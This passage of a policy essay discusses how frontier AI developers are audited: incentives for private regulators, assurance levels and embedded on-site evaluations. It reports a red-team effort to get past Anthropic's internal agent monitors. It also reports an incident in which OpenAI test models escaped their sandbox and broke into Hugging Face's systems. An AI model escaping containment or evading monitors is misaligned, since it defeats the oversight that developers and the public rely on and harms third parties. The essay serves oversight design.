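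*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should reward these private regulators. Paying a bounty for each violation caught fails to reward careful regulators, because developers learn how closely their regulator is looking and behave accordingly. A careful regulator therefore deters violations and has none to catch. The paper instead recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless the regulator turns out to have missed a violation that it should have found.

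Suppose a careful inspection costs $1 million more than a careless one, and developers behave safely only if the regulator is careful. A careless regulator catches 20 percent of violations, and a later government check finds half of those the regulator missed. The table shows the regulator's average income after subtracting any extra cost of careful inspection.

| Payment rule | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
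|---|---|---|
| $5 million for each violation it catches | −$1 million | $1 million |
| $5 million unless it missed a violation that the government later finds | $4 million | $3 million |

The bounty rewards the careless regulator for leaving violations to be found, while the second rule rewards the careful one, but only because the government finds enough of the missed violations. If it found only a fifth of them, the careless regulator would earn $4.2 million on average, more than the careful one. Vigilant incentives therefore also need back-checks, and whoever does them must have access to the developer's internal information.

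### The case for letting developers pay

It is reasonable for the companies that create the risk, rather than taxpayers, to pay for audits. AI Frontiers also sets out the main argument for private verifiers, although it rejects the current designs. Like the case for letting developers write their own safety rules, the argument rests on knowledge and speed. Verifiers that work with these systems every day could update their standards much faster than a legislature, and competition between them would encourage better methods.

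Whether competition has this effect depends on who reads the reports. If customers only check whether an audit took place, the cheapest and most lenient auditor will win. But a bank that wants to buy an AI system may ask who audited it and what the audit left out. To win that contract, the developer needs an auditor the bank trusts, so a reputation for strictness is worth money. Desai suggests that reports state their scope, limits and main findings so that buyers can compare audits.

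Business customers can protect themselves in this way because they will use the product. Nobody is in the same position for a risk that falls on the general public, such as a model helping someone design a weapon, so the argument for letting developers choose is weakest for the most serious harms.

A developer may also be more open with an auditor it has chosen. A company that fears leaks might answer only the exact questions asked by a team the state imposed, but let an auditor it chose talk freely to its engineers. This is a fair reason to give developers some say in the selection, but they don't also need the power to dismiss an auditor whose findings they dislike.

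### Four levels of assurance

Even a fully independent auditor can judge only the evidence it sees. Neither California law gives auditors a right to any particular evidence, so the client can also largely decide what they see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a report deserves.

| Level | Basis for the audit | What the auditor can conclude |
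|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies about a particular system | The system has certain properties, provided that the information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some matters still taken on trust |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception |
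| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that tries to deceive the auditor | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important |

Suppose a developer says it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. At the first level, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring system and test a copy of it. At the second, the auditor could also inspect real logs and interview the engineers. At the third, the auditor might compare the logs with other records, such as how much computing power the agents used. At the fourth, the auditor would have to establish that no agents were running outside the system, which is as difficult as proving that a company has carried out no secret training runs.

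Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them so.

An audit can go out of date as soon as the developer changes its system. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each finding state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when any of them changes. They also recommend thorough periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

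### Working inside the company

An auditor can't reach the second level by sending queries to a finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators get much the same access as employees and usually work in the developer's offices. Inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already work on site.

The proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, because they increasingly rely on their best models for their own research before anyone outside can test them. Evaluators would examine whether the company's monitors detect harmful behaviour by its AI agents and whether anyone acts on the alarms. They would also check what the agents have permission to do, whether the agents can get around those limits, and whether the models behave deceptively at any stage of their development.

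Charnock and colleagues compare the options for each part of the arrangement.

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Which records can evaluators see? | Infrastructure, staff and documents | Whatever employees doing similar work can see |
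| What can they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee first, then the board, and a government body if neither resolves the problem |

Duration matters because a company can prepare for a visit, just as a platform can time its misreports around scheduled audits. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure. They also list unannounced visits as an option.

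Evaluators get the records they ask for by default. If the developer refuses a request, it must give the evaluators a specific reason. They could then report the refusal, so that readers know which conclusions rest on incomplete evidence.

Other people can act on the findings only if the evaluators have the right to publish them. Under the proposal, the developer sees each report before publication and may remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators keep control of the text and state whether the removals affect their conclusions. A developer could still claim that an embarrassing weakness must stay secret for security reasons, but a deadline for publishing the removed passage after the weakness is fixed would limit this excuse.

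An unresolved problem would naturally go to the board, but the board may share the managers' interest in an early launch. Charnock and colleagues therefore also suggest taking it to special bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They expect governments to play a larger role as the practice matures. The developer would have to publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress, so there would at least be a public record if it ignored a warning.

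Companies have reason to hesitate before letting evaluators into their offices, because evaluators there will see trade secrets, including some unrelated to their work, and may find misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, supervising them and limiting what they can take off site. But an engineer is less likely to admit a problem if a manager is in the interview, so evaluators should be able to speak to staff alone, even if they can't copy files without permission.

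### What METR saw at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, which usually tests models from outside, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A tester with an ordinary account could not have found them, because these monitors watch the company's own agents, not the product customers use.

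The second assessment followed an incident at OpenAI. Models the company was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Testing a released model might have shown that it could carry out such an attack, but not what these agents did.

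The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this work used about $400,000 in service credits that OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

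None of this shows that OpenAI influenced the findings. Free credits aren't profit for the investigators, and OpenAI was the obvious source of both the records and the computing. But a company that supplies the credits can limit how much material an investigation covers without refusing access to any document. A model may also miss the same warning signs as a closely related model. An independent fund could pay for the computing, and investigators could check a random sample of the analysis by hand or with another company's model.

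Both assessments were small, and the companies had agreed to them. Three weeks with one tester is too little to estimate how often such an assessment would miss a serious flaw, and companies that invite scrutiny may not be typical. Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis.

Access can create the same dependence as a fee. An evaluator that accepts no money from a developer still needs permission to return, and its staff may value the chance to study models that nobody else can see. If a critical report could end that access, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism. The contract could require the developer to give several months' notice and publish its reason before ending the assessment, and let the evaluator finish and publish its work in the meantime. A law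 could also require a regulator's approval to end the assessment.
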